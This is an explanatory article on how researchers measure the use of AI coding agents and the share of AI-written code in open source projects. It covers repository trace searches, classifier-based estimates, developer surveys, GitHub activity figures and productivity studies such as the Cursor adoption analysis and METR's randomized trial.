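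Analysts can partly correct for automated downloads. The standard Python installer, pip, sends the package index a signal when it seems to be running in an automated build, so analysts can exclude those downloads. However, pip doesn't recognise every build system. Analysts can also compare an LLM SDK with a general-purpose package that has little to do with AI. If downloads of the SDK rose sixfold in a year while those of the general package rose fourfold, the SDK's use grew by about half relative to the other package. This comparison works only if automated builds inflate both numbers equally. LLM projects are newer on average and may run more tests while they are changing quickly, which would make the relative figure too high.

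## Traces that coding agents leave in repositories

Researchers look for the traces that coding agents leave in repositories because a search for LLM SDKs can't show which programs an agent helped to write. Robbes and colleagues carried out the first large-scale search for these traces. By their lower estimate, coding agents had worked on 16% of established GitHub projects by October 2025. The researchers put the figure at 32% by the end of May 2026.

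### Kinds of trace

Git records who made a commit and which lines changed, but not how the new text got into the file, so accepted completions and code pasted from a chatbot look like typed text. An agent can run commands, so it can make the commit, write the message and open the pull request, and its name may appear at any of these steps. Many agents also read instructions from files in the project, and those files can be evidence that developers use an agent there.

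| Trace | Example | What somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | Wrote guidance for an agent |
| Configuration file | .claude/settings.json | Set up a particular agent |
| Entry in .gitignore | A line with "CLAUDE.md" | Told Git to keep an agent's file out of the repository |
| Co-author line | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Made a commit with an agent's help |
| Agent account | A pull request from Copilot's account | Gave an agent a whole task |
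| Branch name | A name that starts with "copilot/" | Let an agent prepare changes on a branch, a separate line of work |
| Label | "codex" on a pull request | Marked the request as an agent's work |

Instruction files are ordinary text. In a study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, their most common contents included coding conventions, project structure, and how to build and test the project. AGENTS.md began as the file for OpenAI's Codex, but by June 2026 the format's website listed 24 agents that use it, so the file no longer identifies the agent.

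The first three traces show that somebody prepared to use an agent, and the other four show that an agent did some work. Many projects have only one of the two types of evidence, so searching only for files misses a large share of users.

### How "Agentic Much?" searched

Robbes and colleagues took their projects from a database of public GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars. A project needed at least 5,000 lines of code and at least 100 commits, including one in the previous three months, and it could not be a fork. On 29 August 2025, 130,621 projects qualified, or about one in 3,000 public repositories. The researchers then removed about 500 collections of personal settings files and lost about 900 projects to technical failures, mostly because the repositories were no longer publicly available, which left 129,134 projects.

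Later rounds used the same list of projects, so a rise in the adoption rate can't come from new projects joining the sample. But a project abandoned in September 2025 stays in the denominator even though it can no longer adopt an agent.

To write the detection rules, the researchers read each agent's documentation, inspected repositories that probably used it and tested their guesses with searches on GitHub. By October 2025 they had rules covering 48 agents: 86 for file names, 20 for branch names and four for labels. They also had a list of names that agents use as authors or co-authors. They rejected rules that matched too much. For example, they left out CONVENTIONS.md, the file name that Aider's makers recommend for its instructions, because many projects use that name for guidelines meant for people.

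The researchers first compared every project's file list and .gitignore file with the rules, then searched commits and pull requests since 1 January 2025. Codex marks its pull requests but not its commits, so when a pull request matched a rule, the researchers attributed all the commits in it by the pull request's author to the agent. They counted only work that reached the main version of the project, which excludes agents' rejected proposals.

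### The lower and upper estimates

In October 2025, 10,191 projects (7.89%) had file traces. Of these, 8,257 had visible agent files, and the other 1,934 mentioned such files only in .gitignore. Searching commits takes much longer, so the researchers searched only a random sample of 15,783 projects without file traces. They found agent commits in 1,364 of them, or 8.64%. If that rate holds for all 118,943 projects without file traces, about 10,279 more projects used agents, bringing the total to 15.85% of all projects.

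On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of 128,018 projects had file traces of coding agents. The researchers also found agents in the commits of "a further 11.51%", which is a share of the 112,551 projects without file traces. That is about 12,955 projects, or 10.1% of the whole sample, so 22.20% of all the projects had traces in their files or commits.

If *f* is the share of projects that have file traces and *c* is the share of the remaining projects that have agent commits, the lower estimate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*c*.

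The upper estimate also allows for projects that use agents but leave neither kind of trace. Nobody can observe these directly, so the researchers tested the commit search on projects with file traces. In October, the search found agent commits in only 54.14% of them. If this detection rate, *d*, is the same for projects without file traces, the search missed about 85 agent-using projects for every 100 it found there. The upper estimate is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*c* / *d*.

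| Projects | Date | File traces (*f*) | Agent commits among the rest (*c*) | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 31 October 2025 | 7.89% | 8.64% | 15.85% | 22.60% |
| Older | 21 February 2026 | 12.08% | 11.51% | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Older | Early April 2026 | 14.70% | 13.79% | 26.46% | 32.89% |
| Older | End of May 2026 | – | – | 31.63% | 38.23% |
| New | Early April 2026 | 60.03% | 29.53% | 71.83% | 76.15% |

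The lower estimate for May is well above the upper estimate for October, so uncertainty about hidden users can't explain the growth. A longer list of rules may have added a little to the growth, since the researchers were tracking more than 50 agents by 2026. The estimates also count past use, so they can hardly fall.

A scan of about 217,000 repositories in October 2025 found agent traces in only 4.9%. Differences in detection rules and samples could easily explain the gap between this figure and 15.85%. Most of the 15.85% comes from commits and .gitignore entries, and only 6.39% of the projects in that sample had a visible agent file. The October sample is also two thirds larger, so it probably includes more small and less active projects, where agents are rarer. In the October data, 4.7% of the smallest tenth of projects by lines of code had file traces, compared with 10% of the largest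 tenth. By number of pull requests, the share was 4.7% in the lowest tenth and 15.7% in the highest.

### Agent files without agent commits

In October, 41.2% of the projects with visible agent files had no commit that Robbes and colleagues could link to an agent. Some of these projects may not use agents, since a developer can add an instruction file, try the agent briefly and then stop. About a quarter of the projects had never changed their agent files after adding them, though some had added them only recently. In other projects, developers may use agents constantly but make every commit themselves.

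The two explanations have opposite effects on the estimates. In February, 61.03% of projects with file traces also had agent commits. If half of the others didn't use agents, the lower estimate would fall from 22.2% to 19.8%, and the upper estimate from 28.7% to 23.1%. The upper estimate would fall further because the commit search would have found a larger share of the projects that did use agents. If none of the others used agents, both estimates would be 17.5%, the share of projects with at least one agent commit.

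The true figure could also be above the upper estimate, because that estimate assumes that agent users without agent files are as likely to leave traces in commits as those with them. Somebody who keeps an agent's files out of a repository may also keep its name out of the commits. If the search found agent commits for only 40% of the users without files, the February figure would be about 37%.

The length of a project's agent instructions does not indicate how heavily it uses agents. Among projects with agent commits, the share of commits made with an agent had almost no correlation with the number, length or revision of the agent instruction files (at most 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

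### Newly created projects

By the lower estimate, agents had worked on 72% of the new projects in the follow-up by Robbes and colleagues. The agents had also done more of the work in each project. The next table covers only projects with visible agent files and groups them by the share of their commits since adoption that show traces of an agent.

| Commits that show an agent | Older projects, October 2025 | Older projects, April 2026 | New projects, April 2026 |
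|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 31.5% | 23.0% |
| Under 1% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 1–5% | 16.1% | 17.9% | 13.4% |
| 5–20% | 17.6% | 22.6% | 15.6% |
| Over 20% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 41.2% |

Very high shares are common among new projects but rare among older ones. The number of new projects rises slightly at shares above 80%, which suggests that some developers leave nearly everything to the agent.

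The follow-up also offers some evidence on whether the entry rules favour projects with agents, as the researchers worried. File traces appeared in 49% of the new projects that had only just passed 100 commits and in 69% of those with the most commits. If the pattern continues below 100 commits, a lower threshold would have reduced the overall share. File traces were also more common in the youngest of the new projects (72%) than in the oldest (44%). Adoption was rising at the time, but a project only a few weeks old must also have reached 100 commits very quickly to enter the sample.

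New projects also differ in kind from older ones. Among projects that use agents, Rust's share rises from 5.3% of the older ones to 10.5% of the new ones, while Java's falls from 3.1% to 0.7%. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and developers who build such tools are unusually likely to use an agent themselves. The 72% therefore describes the sort of open source project that people started and promoted in late 2025 and early 2026, and may not apply to other new software, such as a bank's payroll system.

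### What the search misses

Developers can easily remove most traces. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its co-author line, and Codex has one that changes the names of its branches. Robbes and colleagues also found projects whose instruction files tell Claude Code not to sign its commits, and one developer had set up an automatic job to delete the labels Codex adds. Some agents, such as OpenCode, may not sign commits at all. Others run on a provider's servers and never store their settings in the repository. Many developers like to check the agent's changes and then commit them by hand.

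Traces are a poor guide to which agent is most popular. In April 2026 the researchers found Claude Code in about half of the older projects with traces and three quarters of the new ones. Its lead over other agents is probably real, but Claude Code signs its commits by default and Codex doesn't, so the same amount of use leaves more traces of Claude Code.

Robbes and colleagues think that hidden use is especially common in new projects. The median commit without an agent trace added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, while the median for commits with a trace rose only from 30 to 42. The researchers consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that agents made many of the apparently human commits. They are probably right, but new projects might have had larger commits even without agents, because people who start a project write whole features, while people who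 maintain an old one often make small repairs. Comparing the new projects with the first months of projects from 2020 would separate the two effects.

Companies may use agents more than these projects do. Agents are expensive to run, and an employer may pay for a subscription that a volunteer would not. The study includes no private code, so it can't show whether they do.

### False matches

An agent file in a repository does not prove that anyone working on it uses a coding agent. Developers often start a project by copying a template, and if the template contains an AGENTS.md file, every copy matches the search, even if its owner writes all the code themselves. Entries in .gitignore are even easier to inherit, because many people copy a long standard list without reading it.

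In the published counts for April 2026, 49% of older projects that mentioned agent files only in .gitignore had agent commits, compared with 68% of older projects with visible files and 14% of those with no file traces. An entry in .gitignore is therefore some evidence of agent use. Among new projects that mentioned agent files only in .gitignore, 58% had agent commits. Leaving out every new project whose only trace is in .gitignore would lower the estimate from 72% to 67%.

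A project can also be counted as using an agent because its maintainer, who has never used one, accepted a small correction from an outsider who has. This is more likely in projects with many contributors. Suppose that 5% of all contributors leave an agent trace. A project with one contributor has a 5% chance of containing a trace, while a project with 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though each person is no more likely to use an agent.

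Commit counts can also be too high. GitHub lets a maintainer combine all the commits in a pull request into one when merging it. If an agent made one of ten commits and a person made the other nine, the researchers have to attribute the whole combined commit to the agent.

### GitHub's activity figures for 2026

GitHub measures agents by their share of pull requests. According to EconoTimes, agents produced the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. They started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub says activity picked up around June as models improved and agent tools spread, but it does not single out one cause.

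These figures also imply a large increase in pull requests that agents didn't start. If agents' 110 million pull requests in September were just over 40% of the total, the total was at most 275 million. In March, agents started about 18 million, or 17% of roughly 108 million. The remainder rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. It seems unlikely that people nearly doubled their own work in six months. Some of these requests probably contain agent-written code that developers submitted under their own names, and others may come from older automated tools such as Dependabot.

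Other counts are much lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) searched one million open source repositories for pull requests that listed agents as co-authors, and found that their share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. GitHub's figure was already 17% in March. A search for co-authors misses agents that aren't credited, and AI World chose repositories that it considers critical, whose maintainers may be slower to allow agents' contributions. GitHub's activity totals also generally include private repositories.

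The 40% refers to pull requests when they are opened, and a pull request that an agent starts may not be accepted. The share among merged pull requests could be higher or lower. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the twelve months to 30 September, an average of about 107 million a month.

In the same twelve months, GitHub recorded 17.9 billion pushes and 34.3 billion commits, or about two commits per push. Activity was rising fast by the end of the period, and September alone had 7.38 billion commits, more than a fifth of the year's total. Repositories with an agent configuration file had far more commits on average than those without.

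GitHub's earlier figure of 986 million for 2025 is a poor baseline for both pushes and commits, because GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses the number for pushes in its title and for commits in its text. EconoTimes notes that GitHub recalculated 2024 and 2025 for the 2026 report with matching definitions and twelve-month periods, so the report's comparison of the 17.9 billion pushes with those two years is fair.

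### A few heavy users

Forty percent of pull requests could come from a very small share of developers. A million people could have produced all 110 million in September if each had used agents to open an average of just under four a day. That is less than half a percent of GitHub's 225 million users. The real number is probably larger, but pull requests alone aren't enough to determine it.

Coding agent use in open source is concentrated. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 repositories, an average of nearly 11 per repository, and found that intensive use was limited to a fairly small group of projects. In the follow-up by Robbes and colleagues, one developer had 110 new repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft had.

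How much such people distort a figure depends on what it counts. Removing the 110 repositories would barely change the estimate of 72%, because they are only about 1% of the new projects with traces. These people's share of commits or pull requests could be much larger, since one person can leave dozens of agents running overnight.

Lines of code are an even worse measure. Robbes and colleagues drew a random sample of 790 commits made with Claude Code. The median commit added 70 lines, but the average was 3,743. The largest added 1.6 million, more than half of all the lines added in the sample. Those lines probably came from a data file or a copied library rather than being written by a person or an agent.

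## Estimating how much code AI wrote

A search for traces misses code from chatbots and completion tools. Researchers can look for it with a program called a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to tell functions written by people from those written by AI. They can then run the classifier over years of commits, including those from before coding agents existed.

The preprint *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub in December 2024. A revised version published in *Science* (Daniotti et al., 2026) puts the figure at 29%.

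### Training the classifier

A classifier needs examples whose authors are known. The researchers built theirs in four steps:

1. They collected 4,000 Python functions written by people. Some came from GitHub projects of 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Others came from HumanEval and a related collection, which contain short programming problems with solutions, so that the examples would include more recent styles.
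2. They asked an LLM to describe each function in English, including its input and output.
3. They gave the description to a second LLM and asked it to write the code. The models they used were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.
4. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest.

Each human-written function is paired with an AI-written version that does the same job. Without these pairs, the classifier might learn to recognise what the code is about instead of who wrote it, for example if most of the AI examples happened to be about web pages. The second LLM never sees the original code, so it can't copy its structure.

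An invented pair shows the kind of difference a classifier might use. A person in a hurry might write:

```
def avg(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

An LLM asked for a function that averages a list might write:

```
def calculate_average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of a list of numbers."""
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A careful programmer could also have written the second version, so a classifier can only give a probability.

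The classifier is based on GraphCodeBERT, a language model already trained on code. GraphCodeBERT converts a function into a list of numbers that reflects the function's words and symbols, its comments, and how values pass from one variable to another. An added layer turns those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it ignores the rest of a longer function.

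In the published test, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time. Its average true-positive rate, the share of AI-written functions it recognises, was 0.95. According to the preprint, the researchers also used the test examples to choose the best version of the classifier, so its true performance may be slightly lower.

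### Results for 2024

The preprint covers 80 million commits by 200,000 developers. The published version covers about 31 million commits by 160,097 developers, from which the researchers extracted 5 million functions. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States. The other 60,000 came from random samples of 2,000 a year from 2019 to 2024 in each of five other countries. The researchers relied on the locations developers gave in their GitHub profiles.

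The analysis included a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. The results therefore cover only new or mostly rewritten functions and exclude small repairs and any code outside a function.

| Country | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
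| China | 11.7% | 12% |

Some of the published figures come from *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where the study's researchers work. France and Germany swapped places between the two versions, so a difference of one point between countries means little. The gap between the United States and China is much too large to be explained by such changes between versions. Daniotti et al. point out that OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and that many Chinese programmers use another site, Gitee, whose code the study doesn't include.

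The US share was about 5% in 2022 and rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The institute's headline uses the present tense, and the paper says AI "currently" writes 29% of US Python functions, but the data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code. The 29% therefore reflects developers' use of chatbots and code completion, and the share in late 2026 is probably much higher.

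Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been there longest. The researchers measured experience by years on GitHub, so a programmer with a 20-year career and a new account counts as a beginner. They inferred gender from first names and found no difference in AI use between men and women. They also used the estimates to study whether AI use increases the number of commits.

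### Correcting for errors

The share of functions that a classifier flags is not the share that AI wrote, because it misses some AI functions and wrongly flags some human ones. Let *y* be the true AI share, *t* the detection rate (the share of AI functions that the classifier flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of human functions that it flags). The flagged share, *d*, combines both groups:

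*d* = *ty* + *f*(1 − *y*)

Solving for *y* gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use:

*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 30% of all functions, the true AI-written share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%, because the missed AI functions and the false positives almost cancel out. If it flags 6%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1%, because most of the flagged functions are false positives.

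Small shares are therefore hard to measure. If the real false-positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the estimate for the second case would double to just over 2%, while the first would rise by only one point. The classifier is also much less reliable for judging a single function than for estimating a total. About 88% of the functions it flags are really AI-written when it flags 30% of all functions, but only 18% are when it flags 6%. If few employees at a company used AI, a company that used such a tool to catch them would mostly accuse people who hadn't used it.

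The corrected share should be zero for years before AI coding tools existed, and the preprint's estimate for the United States in 2020 was 0%. This suggests that the false-positive rate was about right for code from 2020, but human-written code from 2024 may look different.

### Newer models and changing styles

The correction works only if the error rates measured on the test examples also apply to the code being studied. A new generation of models can change the detection rate. Suppose the classifier above recognises only 60% of the functions that newer models write, and AI's true share rises from 29% to 50%. The classifier would flag 32.5% of functions (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50). A researcher who still assumed a detection rate of 90% would calculate a share of 32% and conclude that AI's share had barely changed.

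Daniotti et al. tested the classifier on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. It still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on code from the newer models improved the results. The newer models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released by May 2025, according to the study's replication files, *Data from* (2026). The test therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier would recognise code from the models of late 2026. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of AI-written code, warns more generally that high accuracy on familiar kinds of code is little indication of performance on other kinds.

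Another reason coding agents may be harder to detect is that they usually read a project's existing code first and often have written instructions to follow its conventions. The AI twins were generated from a short description, with no project around them. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which LLMs either wrote code from scratch or rewrote a human's code. The rewritten code stayed much closer to the human original.

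Many functions are also written partly by a person and partly by AI. A developer might accept a function from Copilot, then rename its variables and delete half of the comments, or write a function by hand and ask a chatbot to add the comments. The classifier has to label each of these functions as either human-written or AI-written, although neither label describes it well.

People may also pick up habits from the AI code they read, which would raise the false-positive rate. If the rate for the classifier above rose from 5% to 15%, a flagged share of 30% would mean that AI wrote 20% of the functions, not 29%. The HumanEval examples only partly guard against this, because people may write code for short test problems differently from code in a working project.

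Tamura and Tsugawa provide some evidence that styles are converging. They studied the names of functions, parameters and variables in public GitHub repositories created between 2015 and September 2025. They described each repository with 27 measures, such as the average length of its function names and how many names join words with underscores. They calculated the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter, with a smaller distance meaning more similar names. In Python, it fell from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of about 20%. The latest projects in the other five languages also showed less variety, though the decline began at different times.

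Python function names averaged 16.0 characters in projects with commits that mention an AI tool such as Claude or Copilot, compared with 13.7 in other projects. But only 4.0% of new Python repositories had such a commit. Those repositories appear in about 8% of all possible pairs of repositories (1 − 0.96²), so even if the distance in all those pairs fell to zero and the other pairs stayed the same, the average distance would fall by only about 8%.

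Most of the 20% drop must therefore have another source. It could be AI use that no commit mentions, people imitating AI code, or something unrelated, such as a change in the kinds of project people start. Tamura and Tsugawa don't claim that LLMs caused the drop, and they didn't test whether names are moving towards the style of the projects that mention AI. Their results make a rising false-positive rate plausible, but they didn't measure it.

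Detectors are hard to check on real code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025. The comments that the detectors flagged as AI-written contained relatively few grammatically correct sentences and few of the words that LLMs tend to overuse, so people probably wrote some of them.

### Using Python to represent all code

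Daniotti et al. estimate that Python makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub. Applying the 29% to all software assumes that developers use AI as much for the other 83% as they do for Python, and as much in companies' private projects as in public ones.

JetBrains' survey *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) supports the first assumption for some languages but not for others. It reports that agents wrote 48–51% of the code of developers who mainly use Python or Java, close to the average of 47% for all developers. The share was 54–55% for Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. C and C++ developers were the least likely to use agents and wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand. Estimates based on Python may therefore be reasonable for developers overall but poor for C++ code, such as the code in cars and operating systems.

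Researchers can avoid this problem by training classifiers on more languages. Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2025) built one that detects AI-written code in ten languages. The second assumption is harder to test without access to private code. *An Exploratory Study* found more AI-like code in public repositories maintained by companies than in other public repositories, which suggests that estimates based on all public projects may be too low for companies.

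### What developers and companies report

Researchers can also ask developers how much of their code AI wrote. The rise from 28% to 56% in the State of Web Dev AI survey comes from the question, "What proportion of the code you produce is AI-generated?" The 56% appears in the results article quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026). *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) gives 54%, although Greif runs the survey. The two-point difference is small compared with the rise.

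| Source | Date | What the share describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | Committed or contributed code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" | 42% |
| DX | Early 2026 | Merged code that AI wrote | 27.4% |
| LeadDev | April 2026 | Code for which a team uses AI | 25% or less in most teams |
| State of Web Dev AI | April 2026 | Code that respondents produce with AI | 54% or 56% |
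| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Code for work in the past month, "fully generated by AI agents" | 47% |

DX, which sells software for measuring development teams' work, reports that its figure rose from 22% in the previous quarter. DX plans to compare these results with an automatic measure. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, says in *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) that startups rely on AI more than large companies do.

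Differences in definition account for part of the spread. A function that a developer wrote with several suggestions from Copilot would count under Sonar's wording but not under JetBrains'. Sonar also surveyed only AI users, who predicted that the share would reach 65% by 2027.

JetBrains asked about three kinds of code separately. On average, developers said that agents fully generated 47% of their code, and that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without AI. These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, which JetBrains replaced with their midpoints. For example, someone whose true shares were 98%, 1% and 1% would choose "81%–99%" once and "1%–20%" twice, and JetBrains would record 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%. Scaling the averages to total 100% would reduce the agents' share from 47% to about 42%.

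Such averages also hide large differences between developers. About 22% of respondents said that agents generated more than 80% of their code, while a group making up nearly a quarter of the sample still wrote about three quarters of its code by hand.

The average of developers' personal shares can also differ from AI's share of all code. Suppose one developer writes 1,000 lines by hand and another produces 9,000 lines with an agent. The average of their personal shares is 50%, but AI wrote 90% of the code. If heavy users of agents produce more code than other people, AI's share of all code is higher than the survey averages suggest. Daniotti et al. avoid this problem by counting functions, so developers who write more code have more influence on the result.

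The JetBrains survey found the opposite of two patterns from 2024. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers said that agents generated more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe, whereas China had the lowest share of AI-written code in the classifier's results. Senior developers were also more likely than juniors to leave most of their code to agents, while in 2024 GitHub's newcomers used AI the most. Use may have changed, since Chinese companies have released strong models of their own and agents may suit people who can judge a large change quickly. But the JetBrains figures come from a survey, cover only agents and include private work, so comparing them with the 2024 results can't show whether it did. *The Hype Meets the Data* reports that less experienced developers still relied on AI more in the State of Web Dev AI survey.

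All of these answers depend on memory and honesty. Few people count their lines of code, and Daniotti et al. cite research suggesting that some workers under-report AI use to avoid being judged. Developers whose managers have ordered everyone to use AI have a reason to over-report it.

Companies also publish figures for how much of their code AI writes. Daniotti et al. find their 29% estimate "remarkably similar" to what Microsoft and Amazon had claimed, and take this as a sign that their result holds beyond public Python code. The agreement is only weak support, because the press reports they cite for the companies' claims date from spring 2025, several months after the study's data end, and a company's figure may cover other languages and count something other than functions.

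### Suggested, accepted, committed and surviving lines

"AI writes 30% of our code" can refer to code at several stages. A tool suggests lines, and the developer accepts some of them. The developer then edits or deletes part of the accepted text before committing it, and later changes remove more. Suppose a developer uses a completion tool for a week and types another 250 lines by hand:

| Stage | Lines from AI | Lines from the developer | AI share |
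|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the tool or typed | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| Accepted or typed | 300 | 250 | 55% |
| Committed | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Still there three months later | 120 | 180 | 40% |

The company could truthfully report any of the four shares. It could also report that developers accept 30% of suggestions (300 of 1,000), which readers could easily mistake for the share of code that AI wrote.

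The stage at which AI-written code is counted often depends on who is measuring. The maker of a completion tool can log what the tool suggests and what the developer accepts, but may not see whether the code is later changed or deleted. *Who is using AI to code?* applies its classifier to committed functions, and DX's figure is for merged code, which has also passed whatever review the project requires. The "code you produce" in the State of Web Dev AI question could mean code at any stage after the suggestion.

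Surviving code is the best measure of how much AI has contributed to the software people run, but measuring it takes months and requires a record of which lines AI wrote. A low survival rate isn't always a bad sign, since developers also delete good code when a product changes.

Coding agents make counts of accepted lines even less informative. An agent may write a 200-line file, fail the tests and rewrite the whole file four times before committing it. A tool that logs every line written to the file would record 1,000 lines for a 200-line commit.

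## What adoption figures say about impact

If 83% of developers use AI tools and agents open 40% of pull requests, software companies could be delivering far more than before, slightly more, or no more. To measure impact, researchers have to estimate what the same people or projects would have produced without the tools.

### From use to value

A tool creates value only through several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

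| Step | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Do developers use the tool, and for which work? | Surveys, usage records or agent traces |
| Time | Does a task take less time with it? | Timings of similar tasks with and without the tool |
| Delivery | Does the team finish more work? | Completed features or releases with and without the tool |
| Value | Is the extra work worth more than it costs? | Sales, numbers of users, later repairs and the price of the tool |

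A gain at one step in software development can disappear at the next. Suppose an agent saves a programmer an hour a day. If the finished changes wait a week for the same overworked reviewer, the team delivers no more than before. If the team delivers an extra feature that no customer uses, the saved hour has produced nothing of value.

Researchers can't observe the same week of work both with and without AI, so they estimate its effect by comparing groups. The most reliable method is to decide at random which developers or tasks get the tool, because any other differences between the groups are then due to chance. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare the change among adopters with the change over the same period among similar developers or projects that didn't adopt. Simply comparing users with non-users is much less reliable, because the two groups probably differed before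 anyone used AI.

### Repositories with eight times the commits

GitHub's 2026 report includes a comparison of this weaker kind. According to EconoTimes, GitHub compared repositories created during the year with and without an agent configuration file, and those with the file averaged eight times as many commits. EconoTimes warns that this doesn't show the configuration caused the difference, but a reader could easily conclude that agents make developers eight times as productive.

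One alternative explanation is that people set up agents for projects they take seriously. Suppose agents have no effect on commits, and that serious projects receive 100 commits each while quick experiments receive 5. If 80% of the repositories with an agent file are serious projects, but only 5% of those without one are, repositories with the file would average 81 commits and the others about 10, roughly an eightfold difference.

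A repository's age could have a similar effect. One created in October 2025 had almost a year to collect commits and acquire an agent file, while one created in late September 2026 had a few days.

Agents may also split the same work into more pieces. A programmer might commit once at the end of an afternoon, while an agent commits after every small step. Even without agents, the size of a typical contribution can change. GitHub noted in its review of 2025 that developers were opening shorter, single-purpose pull requests. But splitting doesn't explain every measured gain. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes an analysis in which the gains were largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files.

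Researchers could test each of these explanations. To test whether serious projects account for the gap, they could follow each repository before and after it adds the file, alongside similar repositories that never add one. To test whether the same work is split into more commits, they could measure the size of commits or count something harder to divide, such as releases. Comparing median commit counts would show whether a few repositories with agents running day and night produce most of the difference.

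### Before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the before-and-after check for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers found 806 repositories with a Cursor configuration file and used the date the file was first committed as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched them with 1,380 repositories that had the same main language and similar recent activity but never added the file.

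Their method is called difference-in-differences. If adopters go from 20 commits a month to 30 while the matched projects go from 20 to 27, the estimated effect is 3 commits, not 10. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted Cursor. In support of this, He and colleagues found no significant difference in the groups' trends before adoption.

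Cursor adopters made 55% more commits than expected in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain then disappeared. The average increase over the whole period was 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6% to 12%. GitHub's eightfold difference between projects that configure an agent and projects that don't is equivalent to a 700% increase. The two figures cover different projects, and agents in 2026 are much more capable than Cursor was in early 2025. Still, the true effect of an agent could be a small fraction of that eightfold difference.

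He and colleagues offer two reasons why the gain faded. One is that code became harder to work with. Warnings from the code checker SonarQube rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Much of this came from the projects having more code. After the researchers allowed for size, the code was still about 9% more complex, but there was no significant effect on warnings. They estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel out the gain in speed, so the added complexity can't be the whole explanation.

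The other reason is that some developers may have stopped using Cursor and left the file in place. The increase did last in months when somebody edited the Cursor files, but editing a file in the repository requires a commit, so those months were active by definition.

Daniotti and colleagues used their classifier's estimates of AI-written code to compare each developer with themselves over time. In the preprint, a rise in AI use from zero to 30% was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter. This method removes fixed differences between people, such as skill, but not changes in their circumstances. A developer who starts a new project might both commit more and use AI more, which would inflate the estimate. Classifier errors probably lower it, because random errors in measuring AI use make its effect look smaller. Like their 29% estimate, this result dates from before coding agents became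 common.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long developers take to complete tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

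Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. Because developers defined the tasks before this decision, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into several. When AI was allowed, developers could still choose not to use it.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, with a confidence interval of 61 to 83 minutes. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

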